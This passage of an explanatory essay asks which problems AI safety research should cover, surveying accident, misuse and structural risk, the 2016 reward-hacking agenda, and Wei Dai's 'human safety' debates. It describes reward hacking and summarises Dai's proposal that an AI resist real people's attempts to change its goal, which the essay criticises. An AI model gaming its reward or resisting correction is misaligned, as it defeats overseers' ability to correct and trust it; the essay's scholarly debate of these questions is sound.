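# Should AI safety research cover problems that AI worsens or could help solve?

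## Three ways a problem can be connected with AI

AI safety is the field of research on preventing harm connected with artificial intelligence. Some researchers try to make AI models behave as their developers want, some test models for dangerous abilities, some study how models work internally, and some write proposals for regulation. They have never settled which harms the field covers, and *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) found no consensus in practice on what makes a research topic part of it. This is partly because a problem can be connected with AI in at least three ways.

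The simplest connection is that AI causes the problem. According to an essay in TIME, the Dutch tax authority relied on risk profiles created with AI, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty by asking them to pay back large sums.

AI can also worsen a problem that exists without it. Phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving up a password, was common years before chat assistants existed. A program that writes fluent text lets one fraudster send many more messages, and more convincing ones. If every such program were switched off, ordinary phishing would remain.

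In the remaining, less familiar kind of connection, some feasible way of designing AI would reduce the problem, whether or not AI caused it. We can call such problems design-reducible. For example, a tired parent might misremember the dose of a child's medicine and ask a chat assistant to confirm it. People made this mistake long before computers existed, but an assistant trained to question an unusual dose will catch some of the mistakes that one trained to please would let through.

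The groups overlap because they rest on different comparisons. Whether AI worsens a problem depends on how the world with AI compares with a world without it, while whether the problem is design-reducible depends on how two ways of building the AI compare. The medicine dose can belong to both groups. If the parent would otherwise have rung a pharmacist who would have caught the error, the agreeable assistant has made an old problem worse, and a more sceptical assistant would still reduce it. Whether AI caused a problem or worsened it also depends on how the problem is described. Officials accused innocent people of fraud before anyone profiled them by computer, so in the Dutch affair AI caused the problem if that means those particular accusations, and worsened it if that means wrongful accusation in general.

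Just Security's 2023 article *Weighing the Risks* classifies problems in a partly similar way. It separates old problems that AI worsens, such as bias and the exploitation of workers, from new problems that AI creates and from the loss of control over powerful systems. It adds that some old problems, such as disinformation and job losses, may grow so much that they become new kinds of problem. It has no group for problems that better-designed AI might reduce. That group is the most contestable of this section's three, because a problem can belong to it even if AI did nothing to cause or worsen it.

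### How an aligned system can still do harm

Much of the field's technical work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. Some people have used the word more broadly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, recalled in his *Alignment Newsletter* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, had once defined an aligned AI as one that produces good outcomes when run. By that definition, an aligned system could hardly do harm. The narrower definition is useful because it separates the question of whether a system does what somebody wants from the question of whether what they want is good.

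Harms from AI are usually classed as accident, misuse or structural risks, three terms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) set side by side in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. An accident risk is a risk of harm from an AI system that behaves in a way nobody intended. Their standard example is a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. A misuse risk comes from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they act out of malice, for example by making a deepfake (a realistic but synthetic picture or recording) to disrupt politics, or by automating phishing. By 2019, the prevailing approach was to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this left out a great deal, and argued for attention to structural risk as well, which is the risk that AI causes harm by changing the incentives and surroundings in which people and institutions act.

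Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that accident and misuse both focus on the last step in a causal chain, so the remedy targets one agent, by making an engineer more careful or keeping a tool away from a criminal. When a risk is structural, changing any one agent would leave it about the same. Their example is the railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to the outbreak and scope of the war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful for explaining structural risk than for showing how large it is.

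Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. If AI makes it much easier to track submarines and missiles, even a state with defensive aims may feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war could be fought without any AI systems. They leave open how plausible this is.

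Real cases mix the categories. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The immediate cause was therefore an accident, or perhaps negligence, but commercial and career pressure led to it. The labels also imply different things about blame. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX incidents accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural"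 suggests that no particular person or firm was in the wrong.

An aligned system can do harm most directly by helping a malicious user. A text generator that does exactly what a fraudster asks is aligned with the fraudster. If its developers wanted it to refuse, they have failed to align it with themselves, but when a fraudster trains his own model, there is no other developer who wants it to refuse.

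*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of risks that AI poses to whole societies, illustrates harm through competition with a fictional story. Software firms sell an assistant that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works, and managers let it run more and more of the company. Firms that keep people in charge cannot match the prices of automated rivals, and they fail. The automated firms prefer to trade with each other because they are all fast, and eventually mining, construction, transport and manufacturing companies form a loop that needs no human input. Their boards can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down without great suffering.

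This story is not evidence that such an outcome is likely. One could also call its ending an alignment failure, since the firms end up with goals at odds with human survival. But nobody could have found that failure by inspecting the assistant when the first manager bought it and was pleased with it. *TASRA* also gives a real, smaller-scale example of harm from interaction. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that made the US stock market lose over a trillion dollars in value in minutes. People were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage.

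Competition may also keep developers from using the alignment methods they have. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the advantage of being first pushes developers to deploy quickly, so even a full solution to alignment might not be implemented properly, and a firm that slows down risks losing ground to less careful ones. Shah was less worried about this than he thought the typical researcher was. He reasoned that racing gains a developer slightly more power but slightly raises the chance of extinction, which is a bad trade even for that developer, so he expected caution to be the stable outcome. He said he would worry more if people disagreed about whether the danger was real. His argument depends on the racing developer being harmed too, so it is much weaker where the harm falls mainly on other people, as with lost jobs and eroded privacy, both of which Zwetsloot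 and Dafoe trace to structural causes.

### The agenda of 2016

AI safety research focused on accidents early on, in large part because of one paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Amodei, Olah and four colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought that public discussion dwelt too much on superintelligent machines and so invited speculation. They wanted problems on which a machine-learning researcher could run experiments straight away. Their subject was accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design, and they noted that public discussions often used the name "AI safety" for the effort to reduce them.

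Amodei and colleagues found five such problems and sorted them by where the design goes wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example. The designers may give the robot the wrong objective. If they reward it only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect), and if they reward it for an environment free of messes, it may disable its own vision so that it finds none (reward hacking). Or the designers may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw out a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone, and the office staff will not answer a question about every object, so it has to learn good behaviour from occasional checks (scalable oversight). Finally, the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong. The robot may experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (a failure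 of safe exploration), or carry habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (a failure of robustness to distributional shift).

In all five problems, success means that the system does what its designer intended. This standard made the problems definite enough to test, but it also excluded a good deal. Near the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues listed some of the excluded topics as related problems, with a line on each: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. They called this research urgent and promising and expected it to intersect with their own. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call abuse "misuse", and a good part of what they call structural risk falls under "policy", by which Amodei and colleagues meant predicting and responding to the economic and social consequences of machine learning.

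Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. Five years later, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, called it a landmark and went through the same five problems under the heading "AI Safety". But the guide also described the field as focused on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with human-level ability across all kinds of tasks, whereas the earlier paper was meant to do without such scenarios.

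The social problems on the other list ended up with no clear status. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that people often treat research on bias, misinformation, privacy and the concentration of power as marginal to AI safety or outside it, even though many researchers in the field would probably accept a definition broad enough to include all of these. The broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose is one of several rivals. Human failures had even less of a place in the field. If a designer wants something foolish or cruel and the robot delivers it, that is not an accident in the 2016 sense. Amodei and colleagues came close to this issue in their discussion of side effects, where they wrote that the real aim is to avoid harming the interests of others, including humans. They did not ask whether the people giving the instructions were themselves reliable. Wei Dai, a writer on AI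 safety, later argued that researchers should not assume from the start that they are.

### Belonging to the field and deserving its effort

People debating what AI safety includes often start debating what matters most without noticing that this is a separate question. A game-playing program that exploits a bug to collect points without finishing the game is reward hacking, which belongs to AI safety on almost any definition, but the problem may deserve only a few hours of work. Malaria is an enormous problem, but its size does not make it an AI safety problem.

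*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, supports work on the challenges of a rapid AI-driven transformation on the grounds that they are major, tractable (work on them would make progress) and neglected (few people work on them yet). These are sensible tests for ranking problems, but they also apply to problems unrelated to AI, such as malaria, so they cannot determine which problems fall within AI safety.

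Readers of Shah's newsletter debated whether "AI risk" should mean only technical accidents. One objected that a broader meaning would group many kinds of risk together and suggest to outsiders that all attempts to reduce them were equally worthwhile. Another replied that technical accidents already differ in how much they are worth solving, and that nobody seemed worried about outsiders missing that. The reply is right on that point, but it doesn't address the first reader's other worries about communication, which were that the term would become a buzzword and that machine-learning researchers would come to distrust the people who used it.

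The public dispute of 2023 followed the same pattern. The Just Security article quotes a letter in which the Distributed AI Research Institute called for attention to AI companies' current exploitative practices, and contrasts this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Someone can agree with either side about which harm deserves priority and still think that AI safety includes both. The TIME essay goes further, arguing that treating present harms and future risks as competing concerns makes it needlessly hard to address their shared causes.

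Whether a problem counts as part of AI safety affects its priority in practice but does not determine it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundary of a discipline shapes what its researchers read, whom they work with, and whom the public and politicians treat as experts.

The scope of AI safety depends on which of these three connections is enough to make a problem part of the field. Hardly anyone denies that at least some of the harms AI causes qualify. If it is enough that AI worsens a problem, then fraud, disinformation and the risk of nuclear war also qualify, at least in part, and the people who study them have a claim on the field's funding and access to governments. If it is enough that a feasible design would reduce the problem, then the failings of human judgement qualify too, and possibly much more, because AI systems could ease most human troubles. Too narrow a definition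 could leave nobody responsible for preventing some serious harms, but a broad enough one would include even malaria and give funders who want to support AI safety no reason to reject any project.

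## The argument from unsafe humans

Wei Dai made his case in two short posts in December 2018, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. He started from the premise that many of the problems researchers find in AI systems probably have counterparts in people.

One is distributional shift, as when the cleaning robot applies what it learned in an office to a factory floor. Another is adversarial examples, inputs that someone has chosen or altered to make a system go wrong. Changes to a photograph too slight for a person to notice can lead an image classifier to mislabel it. Dai pointed out that humans are also a kind of intelligent machine, with parts that learn from experience, and that evolution "designed" them with little foresight. He saw no reason to expect human values to be free of the same faults.

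Dai used an example to show how quickly moral intuition stops giving clear answers. Suppose you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved seemingly sentient creatures. Is it all right to switch the game off? Does it help to save it first, if you never plan to load it again? What if identical creatures live in other copies of the game? Dai thought gut feelings were unreliable here because they developed on a very narrow range of cases. Leaving the game running is not a safe default either, because if switching it off is fine, you may be wasting resources that could do more good.

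Some researchers hope to reach safe and very capable AI gradually, with people checking a modest system, using it to help them check a more capable one, and continuing upwards. Dai compared this to a proof by induction, in which each step relies on the one before. Such a proof needs a sound first step, which here is the people. If a ruler's values would go badly wrong once he held enormous power, an AI that faithfully carries out his wishes will produce a bad result even though alignment has not failed.

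Dai concluded that people who design AI have an obligation to consider whether their designs make human failings worse than other designs would. Dai also saw an opportunity for them to make those failings less dangerous. AI might take over some power from people, if developers can build AI that is safe from the ground up, or it could help people with the safety mechanisms they already have, such as moral and philosophical reflection.

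The obligation has stronger support than the opportunity. It needs little more than the ordinary principle that engineers are responsible for the foreseeable harm their products do. The opportunity depends on the further claim that AI can improve human judgement or safely replace it. Even if AI can, there isn't always a duty to take a chance to do good. For example, a carmaker clearly should not sell a car that encourages drunk driving, but it is less clear that every carmaker must fit a device that prevents it.

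### How AI could corrupt people's values

Dai's first example was an aligned AI that accidentally damages its user's values. He suggested that AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up, and their values then give more or less random answers. It might offer pleasures that some parts of human motivation cannot resist, like much stronger versions of today's addictive games and social media. It might also produce a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument at a user's request.

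The least obvious danger comes from an AI that is trying to find out what its user wants. An assistant might generate a million possible plans for someone's life and show her the ones it expects her to like best. Some will rank highly because they are good for her, and others because they exploit a flaw in how she judges plans. The more plans the assistant searches, the more such flaws it can find. Dai wrote that the AI could in effect be searching for adversarial examples to her values, even though it is sincerely trying to help.

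He acknowledged that people would invent new addictions and other risky technologies even without AI. But he claimed that AI would by default make the problem much worse, because it would speed up these technologies more than the understanding needed to handle them. This is a claim about differential progress, meaning the relative speed of different kinds of progress.

His other example was deliberate manipulation. If many AI systems serve different owners, each owner has a reason to use AI to change other people's values for his own benefit, even if they lose more than he gains. Dai thought attackers would have an advantage because their goal is easy to measure. An AI can check whether its target now holds the desired opinion or behaves in a way that is more profitable for the attacker, and it can learn from what worked. A defending AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information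 and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. Someone could protect herself by refusing all outside contact, even with other people, who might be repeating what an AI had told them. But she would then lose conversations that might improve her moral views.

Dai also thought that manipulation would favour people with simple, fixed values. Someone who is certain that he should maximise the glory of his god can tell his AI to block any message that might change his mind, but someone who thinks she may be wrong about morality cannot do that, because she wants to hear good arguments. One reader suggested that this was one case of a wider problem, in which powerful AI systems do damage by competing even though each is aligned with somebody. Dai replied that AI systems might solve the wider problem by becoming very good at cooperating, perhaps by merging in a way that each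 could verify. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect how much power each side had beforehand, so the people with simple values would keep their advantage.

In *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, Dai later began a list of ways AI could lead to disaster. An entry from October 2020 describes a related, society-wide danger. Persuasion tools, or some other narrow form of AI, could damage people's collective ability to work out what is true so badly that they stumble into some other kind of catastrophe.

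### Richard Ngo's version, and the difference from misuse

A month after Dai's posts, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo included the "human safety problem" in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). He had just attended a conference on beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), where he was surprised by how much people's reasons for working on AI safety varied. He identified at least six arguments that a person could accept independently of one another, and said he did not necessarily endorse any of them.

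In his version of the human safety argument, Ngo claimed that nobody is "safe" in the sense that giving that person absolute power would lead to a good long-term future for humanity. Building an AI that worked out and carried out the values of even a very altruistic person would therefore not be enough. One familiar reason is that power corrupts, and people's morality is bound up with how they want to appear to others. Ngo thought a subtler reason was that we can usually describe people as fairly rational agents who pursue their values, but this description breaks down in extreme cases, such as addictive pleasures and strange moral predicaments. His most extreme case was running his own brain for a billion years. He thought his values would very probably drift into something his original self would reject, but a good future requires somebody's values to stay acceptable for that long.

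A group with good procedures could make the decisions instead of a single person, but Ngo doubted that any known institution would be much safer over such a long time. A small committee is less erratic than an individual, but a large one runs into the problems of democracy, and he did not expect democracy to hold up for thousands of years. To avoid the drift, a reader proposed that the person store a copy of himself, run for 30 days and then hand control to a fresh version of the stored copy. This might work, but it would also keep him from learning anything that takes longer than a month. The reader conceded that even the wisest people, given absolute power for a short time, would probably choose badly in some strange situation.

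Ngo listed misuse as a separate argument, which included AI that helps people invent devastating weapons, AI that makes a dictatorship impossible to overthrow, and the hacking of critical infrastructure. Dai objected that misuse and the human safety problem looked like parts of the same problem, since both arise because people are not safe agents. If an AI pursuing a worthwhile goal destroyed the world through an unlucky experiment, researchers would call that a failure of safe exploration. Dai thought it made sense to call the same mistake by people a failure of human safety.

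Another reader, ESRogs, explained the difference in a way that Ngo endorsed. Misuse suggests people who are careless or malicious in the everyday sense, whereas the human safety problem is that perhaps everyone would be careless or malicious, given enough power and a weird enough situation. Ngo added a test case in which a few unusually wise and kind people controlled the whole world, with an AGI that obeyed their practical commands but could not help them with ethics. The argument from misuse would no longer apply, because nobody else could use AI to do harm, but the human safety problem would remain. Dai accepted the distinction, though he would still have called both "human safety problems".

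This distinction matters for the scope of AI safety because the remedies differ. Surveillance and access controls may stop a criminal, but they don't help if the judgement of the person controlling them fails.

Ngo later wrote, in a note at the top of the post, that he no longer really thought of the human safety problem as an AI safety problem. He gave no reason there, so it is unclear whether he had come to doubt the problem itself or only that it belonged in AI safety. Even in 2019 he had suggested that people might be able to postpone the problem until civilisation was stable.

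Dai, for his part, thought that Ngo had left out an argument. He called it the argument from philosophical difficulty: a good long-term future seems to require correct answers to many hard philosophical questions, and AI could lead people to act before they have them. He could think of five ways for this to go well:

- People answer the important questions in advance and program the answers into AI.
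- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into AI. Dai calls the study of what philosophy is and how it works "metaphilosophy".
- AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or from simulations of them.
- Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before space colonisation, and people spend thousands or even millions of years thinking.
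- AI systems stay obedient to their users, and enough users care about philosophy for their AI systems to protect them and their share of resources until they find the answers.

Dai said he wrote about human safety partly in response to the last of these hopes. Obedient AI would have to keep its users' judgement sound for a long time while other people's AI tried to corrupt it. He thought something was likely to go wrong with any of the five hopes.

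Ngo had suggested that when a field keeps a conclusion but changes its reasons for it, this is a warning sign and weak evidence against the field. Dai answered that concern about human failings was not a late addition. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already taken those failings seriously in his early proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

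One can reconstruct a rule from Dai's and Ngo's posts: a problem belongs to AI safety if AI greatly worsens it, or if some way of designing AI would plausibly reduce it. Neither stated this rule in the posts or in their replies to readers. The obligation and the opportunity that Dai described roughly match the rule's two halves, and Ngo remarked that AGI amplifies the human safety problem but may also help solve it. However, they were explaining what AI developers should do and why the work matters, not trying to define the field's boundary.

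The reconstructed rule also obscures the fact that Dai makes two different comparisons. He compares AI designs with each other when he states the obligation, but he compares a world with AI to a world without it when he describes accidental corruption. An assistant that flatters its users less than any rival may still leave them with worse judgement than if they had no assistant.

### How far the comparison with machines holds

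Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked what the analogy contained beyond the fact that people behave badly on some inputs. He accepted that fact and said he had sometimes worked on the problem, but he thought its details and the available solutions were quite different from those for security flaws in machine learning. This seems right, because an engineer can test a classifier on millions of images and retrain it on its mistakes, while nobody can do that to a judge or a voter.

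Dai replied that the analogy had changed his estimate of how widespread the failures were. He had supposed that people had something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. He now suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, whose edges are hard to define, and badly outside it. Few people would deny that human judgement sometimes fails in unfamiliar circumstances, but the claim that it fails in most of them is much stronger and has less support. It is an empirical claim, so an analogy can't settle it. Dai has called for research that would develop the idea or provide evidence of how much of a problem it is.

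Rohin Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and often know the limits of their knowledge. He expected quick intuitions to be horribly wrong outside familiar environments, but thought a person who stops to think might notice that something is wrong. Dai agreed that careful reasoning among friendly people might eventually reach correct judgements, but argued that it often goes wrong in the short run and that there are probably arguments that fool explicit reasoning just as altered photographs fool a classifier.

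Dai also acknowledged that intuition and reasoning can check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. A reader called cousin_it had argued that reflection was dangerous and instinct the safeguard, because someone whose grand theory justifies killing a class of people to bring about a golden age may still have a gut feeling that it is wrong. Dai came to think that each should check the other. But this fails when someone is so confident in one that it overrides the other, or when both are wrong in the same direction, as often happens when people reason towards what they already want to believe. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which people had got past these defences in others, and he expected the defences to do worse against a powerful AI trying to get past them.

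Shah came to agree, on balance, that persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist, but he still saw an important difference between human reasoning and image classifiers. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments very far from the one in which humans evolved, whereas the adversarial examples that fool classifiers are usually very close to their training data. Human reasoning may therefore be more robust than Dai's picture of a small sensible region suggests. But success at science and engineering is limited evidence about values, because a mistaken moral theory may never produce a failure as clear as a collapsed bridge.

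### Whether values can be wrong by their own standard

A classifier that labels a school bus an ostrich has made a mistake, because the picture shows a bus. One of Dai's readers asked how a person's values could be mistaken in a similar way, if they are the standard by which we judge outcomes. Values might be inconsistent or change over time, but the reader thought those were different problems. He also expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, rather than to rank them at random.

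Dai admitted that he did not know how to treat the question formally, and appealed instead to the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child and applies to familiar situations seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain, and he thought that values produced by random extrapolation were closer to the cosmic ray case. He granted part of the point about alien situations, because people's values apply to their mental models of the world, and someone who can't form a model at all may have no view. But he also worried that the process that builds these models can go wrong. He suggested that many ineffective charities succeed because they fool the part of the brain that estimates how much good we are doing. A donor to such a charity still wants to help people but is mistaken about whether she is helping.

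Another reader argued that the problem is hopeless if people can never recognise the situations in which their values misfire, because solving it would require recognising them. If people can recognise these situations, the reader argued, then their complete values are already immune, and an AI that modelled those values accurately would be immune too. This argument overlooks that people may recognise an error only after it has done harm. A gambler may see at forty that the habit he took up at twenty was a mistake, but an AI that acted on his wishes at twenty would already have helped him lose his money.

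Christiano's wording suggests a more workable standard. He described bad human behaviour as bad from the perspective of the idealised versions of ourselves that we endorse. On this account, a person's values have gone wrong if she would reject them after thinking under conditions she considers good. This standard doesn't require an objective morality, but people may disagree about which conditions are good, and someone whose values have already been corrupted may choose bad ones. It still explains the clearest cases, in which a person is deceived or becomes addicted and later regrets it.

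### Training supervisors and learning from better people

If people are unsafe, developers could try to make AI depend on safer ones. Shah hoped to do this by training the people who supervise AI systems, which would make the technical problem much easier. He imagined each system having a highly trained supervisor and learning from that person's patterns of thought. If someone then asked the system for a dangerous technology, it would consider whether humanity was ready before handing the technology over.

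Dai asked whether these supervisors would also have to stop everyone else from running AI without the same training. If so, they would hold a lot of power, and he thought it would be hard to devise training that reliably kept this power from corrupting them. Shah agreed that this might be a problem but was not sure it ruled out the approach.

Christiano noted that people play two roles in iterated distillation and amplification, an approach he was developing. In this approach, a person works with AI assistants to answer questions too hard for the person alone, developers train a new system to imitate the whole team, and the cycle repeats. The people whose reasoning the system learns from can be specially trained. But trained supervisors can't replace the people who later use the system, because its purpose is to help those users get what *they* want. So even if Shah's plan worked perfectly,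 it would leave ordinary users' values unprotected.

Christiano suggested other measures for those users. Researchers could study which pressures corrupt people's values and how to deliberate well. Developers could make AI better at helping people clarify what they really want, and designers of potentially manipulative products could choose safer default settings. He also suggested trying to give very wise people more influence. Some of this is AI design, but much of it is psychology, philosophy or institutional reform, so accepting Dai's argument would expand AI safety to include some research that has little to do with machine learning.

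Dai had proposed a more radical way to avoid relying on real people. The AI's ultimate goal would be whatever "idealised" humans would want after careful reflection. An idealised human could be a detailed computer emulation of a person's brain, living among other people in a familiar and supportive virtual environment where nobody can manipulate it. Running the emulations would probably take too much computing power, so the AI would begin by learning from actual people, treating them only as a guide to the ultimate goal. If their values later became corrupted, the AI might by then be capable enough to work out the goal without them.

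Shah worried that the idealised people would be too sheltered to judge well. He mentioned the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it. Dai replied that idealised people could also choose to undergo such experiences once they had found a safe way to do so, but would not have strange experiences forced on them before they were ready. Shah accepted this and withdrew the objection.

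A more serious problem with the proposal is that it could stop people from correcting the AI. Dai wrote that the AI should protect itself from real people from an early stage and resist their attempts to change its ultimate goal, since their values might become corrupted in a way it could not yet detect. Many alignment researchers instead want a "corrigible" AI, which lets its operators correct it or shut it down. Dai said that corrigibility was in some ways opposed to safety. Christiano thought that the conflict was over who does the correcting, and that an AI could instead be corrigible to people in some safe environment. But if developers had made a mistake in describing those idealised people, an AI built to resist real ones would not let anyone fix the mistake. Dai's argument gives a good reason to worry about the people in control, but a much weaker reason to remove their control before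 anyone knows how to build a better judge.

### Whether the problem can wait

Shah also suggested that researchers who hope to improve safety in step with AI's abilities might not work on human safety yet because they don't need to solve every problem at the start. Dai accepted this reasoning but thought that these researchers should at least acknowledge that the problem exists and that somebody will have to solve it.

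Christiano's position was more mixed. He expected AI systems eventually to do far more work on good deliberation than people ever will, but he thought a lot of damage could happen before then, especially if the first powerful systems were better at manipulating people than at helping them understand their own values. That is a reason to do some of the work early, but he still chose to concentrate on alignment. He thought he and Dai disagreed mildly about the importance of each problem multiplied by how much progress one more researcher could make on it. He had also spent years building intuitions about his own approach that would be hard to pass on, which gave him a comparative advantage there.

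Dai welcomed Christiano's support but asked, fairly, who *should* work on human safety if people like Christiano should not, since that might exclude almost everyone qualified. Christiano answered that he was unusually well placed to work on something else. That is a good reason for him to do so, but it doesn't show that the problem is unimportant or outside AI safety.

Dai was also puzzled that so few researchers had responded when he raised the subject. One reader replied that people had discussed many of the individual problems, but seldom as machine-learning problems that occur in humans, and thought this framing productive. Shah said he took silence as a weak sign of agreement, since people who agree with a post usually write nothing. He also said that papers on the topic felt harder to publish, which suggests that views about what belongs in the field had some influence on what researchers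 studied.

The two returned to the question in 2020. Shah expected that clear warning signs would lead developers to delay building AGI until they could make one that did not deceive people or work against them. Dai answered that if developers were going to solve that problem anyway, researchers worried about the long term should put more effort into the problems that would remain. He added that some of these might reduce the value of the distant future without killing anyone soon, so AI companies would have less reason to care about them. Shah agreed that, other things being equal, risks that fall only on future people were more likely to go unsolved. But he remained optimistic about all the proposed problems, including the philosophical ones.

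### Dai's position in 2025

By October 2025 Dai had become more alarmed. In an online discussion with the philosopher Toby Ord, who had published an analysis of trends in AI development, he asked whether Ord's rare philosophical training would do more good on the philosophical problems of AI safety. Dai wrote that the alignment teams at AI companies had virtually no oversight from professional philosophers, and he compared this to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists. He thought the situation in AI was even worse because ethics, unlike physics, has no settled results for engineers to learn.

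Ord suspected that his philosophical work was generally more important than his other work, though fewer people asked for it. He estimated that perhaps 50 philosophers engaged with AI safety or effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. He thought few worked on Dai's questions partly because they saw little sign that AI developers wanted the answers or would use them.

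Another philosopher, who had moved into AI safety full-time, said that a few philosophers at Anthropic were working on alignment. He agreed that Dai's questions were very important but considered them close to intractable. Derek Parfit spent decades trying to settle the basic questions of ethics in *On What Matters* and convinced few of his colleagues. The philosopher working on AI safety preferred to wait for corrigible AI assistants with no philosophical views of their own to act on. They could lay out every position on a question, the objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. This would greatly speed up work that now takes human philosophers entire careers.

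Dai doubted this would be enough. The number of arguments and counterarguments grows exponentially, and somebody has to judge which are worth following. Philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. If AI also accelerates technology, urgent questions will arrive faster than people can read the material, and many will be tempted to let the AI decide. He therefore considered it enormously risky to go through the transition to advanced AI, even corrigible AI, without either solving metaphilosophy or making AI competent at philosophy in its own right.

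The other philosopher's plan requires trustworthy assistants to arrive before people make irreversible decisions. It also requires people to wait for the results. Dai did not expect either to happen. He treated the difficulty of the philosophical problems as one more reason to pause or stop AI development. He also asked less of philosophers than he had six years earlier, when he published a list of problems that he hoped many of them would work on as AGI came closer. Now he wanted them to begin by making the problems easier for AI researchers, political leaders and the public to understand.

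## When AI makes an existing problem worse

AI probably makes almost every problem that involves money, information or persuasion a little worse somewhere. If AI safety covers the problems that AI *greatly* worsens, as in the rule reconstructed from Dai's and Ngo's posts, we need to know how much worse a problem has to get and what baseline to compare it with.

Let H(d) be the expected harm from a problem when AI has design d, and let H(0) be the expected harm from the same problem without AI. The added harm is then

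H(d) − H(0).

This notation is specific to this reference. "Expected" means that each possible outcome is weighted by its probability, so a one in a thousand chance of losing 50,000 counts as a loss of 50.

Suppose, using hypothetical figures throughout, that fraud would cost a country 100 this year without AI and costs 160 with it. The added harm is 60, so AI is responsible for 37.5% of the total. The added harm depends on how AI systems are designed. If every assistant refused to write scam messages, fraud might cost only 130, and the added harm would be 30.

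### The choice of baseline

Investigators could in principle find the 160 by adding up victims' losses. They have to estimate the 100, because it describes losses in a world that did not happen, and their estimate depends on what they imagine removing from the real one.

| Baseline | Harm at the baseline | Added harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last year before chat assistants | 80 | 80 | 2.0 |
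| This year, without chat assistants | 100 | 60 | 1.6 |
| This year, without any machine learning | 140 | 20 | 1.1 |
| This year, without the newest assistant only | 158 | 2 | 1.0 |

Comparing fraud with an earlier year is the easiest comparison to make and the most misleading. Fraud would have grown anyway, because more people shop and bank online each year. In the example, fraud would have risen by 20 without AI, out of a total increase of 80.

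Comparing today's fraud with fraud in a world without any machine learning would be too broad a test. Banks use machine learning to spot suspicious payments, and fraud would cost more without those filters. If the filters were good enough, the comparison would show that AI as a whole had reduced fraud. That would be useful to know, but it would not show whether chat assistants had made fraud worse.

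The last row matters when a developer is deciding whether to release a product. If fraudsters already have several good assistants, each developer can truthfully say that its own product adds almost nothing. But the assistants together still add 60. The total is the more sensible figure for deciding whether a research field should study fraud. Otherwise, a harm could disappear from the field's agenda simply because many companies contribute to it.

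### A large ratio or a large amount

"Greatly worsened" could mean that AI multiplies the harm or that it adds a lot of harm. The two meanings give different results for fraud and two other invented problems. One of the two is rare, and AI raises its harm from 1 to 10. The other is enormous, and AI raises its harm from 10,000 to 10,500. Only the rare problem qualifies if AI must at least double the harm, while only fraud and the enormous problem qualify if AI must add at least 50.

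The ratio is easy to manipulate because it depends on how someone describes the problem. Fraud as a whole has grown by a factor of 1.6. Fraud that uses a copy of a relative's voice might have grown from 1 to 21, because few criminals could do a convincing impression without software. Someone who wants AI safety research to cover a problem can keep narrowing the description until H(0) is close to zero. Narrowing doesn't inflate the amount, since the voice scams contribute only 20 of the 60. But someone can inflate the amount by broadening the description, from fraud to crime to human conflict.

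The amount shows how much harm there is to prevent, and AI's share of the total shows how far changes to AI could help. AI causes less than 5% of the enormous problem, so most people who work on that problem should probably ignore AI, even though the harm AI adds to it exceeds all the harm from fraud. A reasonable reading of the test is that AI safety covers the added 500 and leaves the original 10,000 to others, though this doesn't settle who is best placed to work on the 500.

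### Letting less skilled people do dangerous things

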